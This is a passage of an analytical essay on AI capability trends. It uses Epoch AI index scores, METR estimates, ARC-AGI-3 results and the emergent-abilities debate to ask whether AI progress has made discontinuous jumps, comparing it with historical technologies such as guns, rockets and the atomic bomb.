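The answers differ so much because the baseline contains few records. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, whereas the median leader since then has lasted about seven weeks. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 by only 0.3 points. A trend therefore includes a nearly flat year if it begins with GPT-4 but not if it begins with Claude 3 Opus. The estimate of 8 points a year uses models from as early as December 2021, but Epoch AI advises caution with pre-2023 scores.

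The size of the jump also depends on the edition of the index, because Epoch AI refits all the scores as it adds models and tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an earlier edition, which gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and dates it to May 2024. That makes it the highest-scoring model before o1-mini and reduces the jump to five months. The later edition lists two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro separately, with scores of 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for the September version. The May 2024 date therefore probably made the five-month figure too low.

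The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. At the bottom of that range, the old trend would be over 7 points a year, and the jump would equal about eight months of progress at that rate. At the top, there would have been no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so we could not express the jump in years.

Rescaling the whole index evenly wouldn't change these results, but stretching part of it would. For example, if a model's usefulness doubles with every 5 points, extrapolating usefulness in a straight line from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet puts o1-mini 4.4 years ahead instead of 2.0. Nobody knows how usefulness relates to the index, so this isn't a better estimate, but it shows how much the size of a jump depends on the scale.

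### What changed in 2024

The change in growth rate is easier to establish than the size of the jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of AI progress and checks how well each curve predicts the next six months. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

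The three measures were the index itself, a combined score for mathematics, and METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where trial-and-error training is easy because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

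Reasoning training may also not have been the only cause. Epoch AI found the best single breakpoint in April 2024, five months before o1-mini's release. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of faster growth in METR's measure to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without reasoning training are on the faster trend. The index supports this, as the record for non-reasoning models rose about 11 points in a year, from 126.5 in February 2024 to 137.6. Their average of 6 points a year is lower mainly because the record was flat the year before.

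A search for one breakpoint will find one even if growth sped up gradually. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges this and says real accelerations may be more continuous. If so, o1-mini was a modest step on a curve that was already getting steeper.

### Ten years is too long

AI Impacts counts an advance as a discontinuity if it is at least ten years ahead of the previous trend. That threshold works for cathedrals and ocean liners, but AI would hardly ever reach it. At the old rate of 3.0 points a year, a single model release would have to beat the trend by 30 points. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by 24 points, and they came out more than two years apart.

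A field can move more than ten years ahead of its old trend without any single ten-year jump. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new model on 9 November 2026, and Globaia gives its score as 174. If the trend from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had continued, the record would have been about 137 by then. The new record was about twelve years ahead of that trend, less than two and a half years after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AI made this progress through many releases, none of which was ten years ahead of the one before.

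Claude Fable 5.2 was also ahead of the newer trend. If the record had grown by 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's score in June, it would have reached about 168 by November, so 174 was about five months early. But the two scores come from different editions of the index, and refitting can move a score by a few points.

Growth may have sped up again before that. Globaia reports that METR examined models at Anthropic, including unreleased ones, and found that their scores on the company's own version of the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. The 95% interval for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR's wider estimate is a twofold speed-up, most of which it attributes to AI's help with research. Including other companies' models reduces the measured speed-up to 1.4 times. METR thinks this lower figure could be more accurate if Anthropic was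 behind its competitors in 2025 and part of its speed-up came from catching up.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. thezvi adds in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the estimate refers to an internal model, not the one Anthropic released. Globaia also cites writers at the publication Scheme, who point out that a one-time jump in speed fits the data just as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Scores from 2027 should help distinguish the two. After a one-time jump, the new pace would hold, and 2027 would bring about two years of progress at the old rate. With a loop, the pace would keep rising, and 2027 would bring four to five years of progress, according to a model by the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

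### Sudden results on single tests

Progress on individual tests often looks much more abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which a player has to work out both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published it in March 2026, the best AI model at the time scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on 3 September.

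The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, giving the model each situation and managing what it can remember. The lower score comes from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and the higher one from a harness with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Both are real results, but only the lower one is comparable with Claude Opus 5's. A chart that combines the July score and the 99.9% will show a jump that is partly due to the different harnesses.

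Even the comparable scores don't show clearly whether there was a jump, because the answer depends on how the trend is extrapolated. The rise from 0.5% to 30.2% took about four months, or 7.4 points a month. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's further 32.5 points would have taken 4.4 months. They took 1.4, so it was three months early. But a score that can't exceed 100% usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A common correction is to convert scores to odds, the score divided by what is missing from 100%, and extrapolate the odds exponentially. The odds rose about 86-fold between March and July and about fourfold from July to September. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on trend, or slightly late.

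A similar argument took place in 2022 and 2023 over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. If making a model larger could be enough to produce an ability that smaller versions showed no sign of, AI could make jumps that nobody would predict.

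Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused most of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the marker gives credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance of a correct answer = p⁵

A model that gets 50% of the digits right answers 3% of the sums correctly. With 80% of the digits right it answers 33% correctly, and with 95% it answers 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the sudden improvement in arithmetic mostly became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

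Later work found that scoring did not fully explain the jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, and then improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Snell and colleagues showed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that such thresholds can sometimes be predicted. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing.

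The measure that improves smoothly isn't always the one that matters. An accountant can't use a sum with only four of its five digits correct. The arithmetic tests resemble the Atlantic flight of 1919 in this respect. Someone tracking the accuracy of individual digits could have seen the change in test results coming, just as someone tracking the range of aeroplanes could have foreseen the flight.

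### New principles or refinements

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the transformer and reasoning among the landmark discoveries behind today's models. Neither is clearly a new principle or clearly a refinement.

Before the transformer, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a summary forward in memory. A transformer compares the words with one another directly, using a mechanism called attention, so a computer can process a whole passage at once during training. This qualifies as a new principle if we compare only the two designs, but the change was less abrupt in practice. Researchers had added attention to recurrent networks for translation in 2014, and the 2017 transformer paper combined it with several other ideas. Both designs are neural networks that learn from data, so a critic who expects AGI to need something other than neural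 networks would call the change a refinement.

Its effect on performance was large but took years to appear. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates how far better methods have reduced the computing a model needs to reach a given level of performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the resulting estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much extra computing the models then needed. The improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other studies that the remaining ones added less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

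They then compared recurrent networks and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing. Including this effect, they could account for a gain of about 6,930-fold. Roughly nine-tenths of the progress came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Many smaller improvements made up the rest. The result relies on extending trends from small experiments to models far larger than any the researchers trained, so the exact shares are uncertain.

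Such a change need not produce a jump. Suppose a new design needs half as much computing as the old one when both are small, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. A laboratory that switches at the small size gains only a factor of two. After six tenfold increases the advantage is 128-fold, but the laboratory has gained it gradually over the years it took to build larger computers. A chart of performance would show the new principle mainly as faster growth.

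Reasoning models show the opposite pattern, with a familiar design and a more visible step. They are transformers trained first on text, like other language models, but developers then train them further by trial and error, rewarding correct answers. DeepSeek's models allow a fairly clean comparison, because the Chinese company built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its ordinary model V3. In Epoch AI's figures, V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. The gap of 6.6 points is the same as o1-mini's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

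Whether reasoning counts as a new principle depends on whether we look at how the model computes an answer or how it learns. The computation is a refinement, because the same kind of network writes more before it finishes. The change in learning is bigger, because the model is trained on which of its own attempts succeed as well as on imitating text. Trial-and-error learning was already old, though, and AlphaZero had used it for Go and chess years before.

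### Guns, rockets and the bomb against the record

The history of guns suggests that overall performance should follow a fairly smooth curve, with changes of speed but no great leap when a new method arrives. The index looks much like this. Like early guns, reasoning models were also slow, because they write out long chains of reasoning, which takes more time and computing for each answer. The index doesn't account for either. The main difference is that reasoning models set a record immediately, while the gun took about a century to overtake the bow on Kott and colleagues' combined score.

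Language models without reasoning training were still improving after reasoning models appeared in 2024, whereas the rocket case would lead us to expect the old method to be close to its ceiling. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, passed o1-mini's score in February 2025, less than six months after o1-mini appeared. Language models may still have a ceiling, as Brooks and LeCun expect, but the record showed no sign of one by November 2026. The transformer is more like the rocket, because its advantage over recurrent networks was small at first and grew with scale. The V-2 likewise had about the same top speed as the Paris Gun's shell but much more room for improvement.

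If AI made a leap like the atomic bomb, a single step would be far larger than all earlier progress. Measured in doublings, Fat Man's lead over the best chemical explosive was about six times the progress of the previous thousand years. The index rose 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, so a comparable leap would now add more than 200 points in one release. The largest step in that period was 6.6 points, with o1-mini. This doesn't rule out a later leap, because chemical explosives also improved only in small steps until 1945.

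ARC-AGI-3 looks most like the bomb, because the best score rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months. But general models produced that rise, and their overall ability changed much less. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the games in July, scored 161.6 on the index, slightly below the record Claude Fable 5 set in June.
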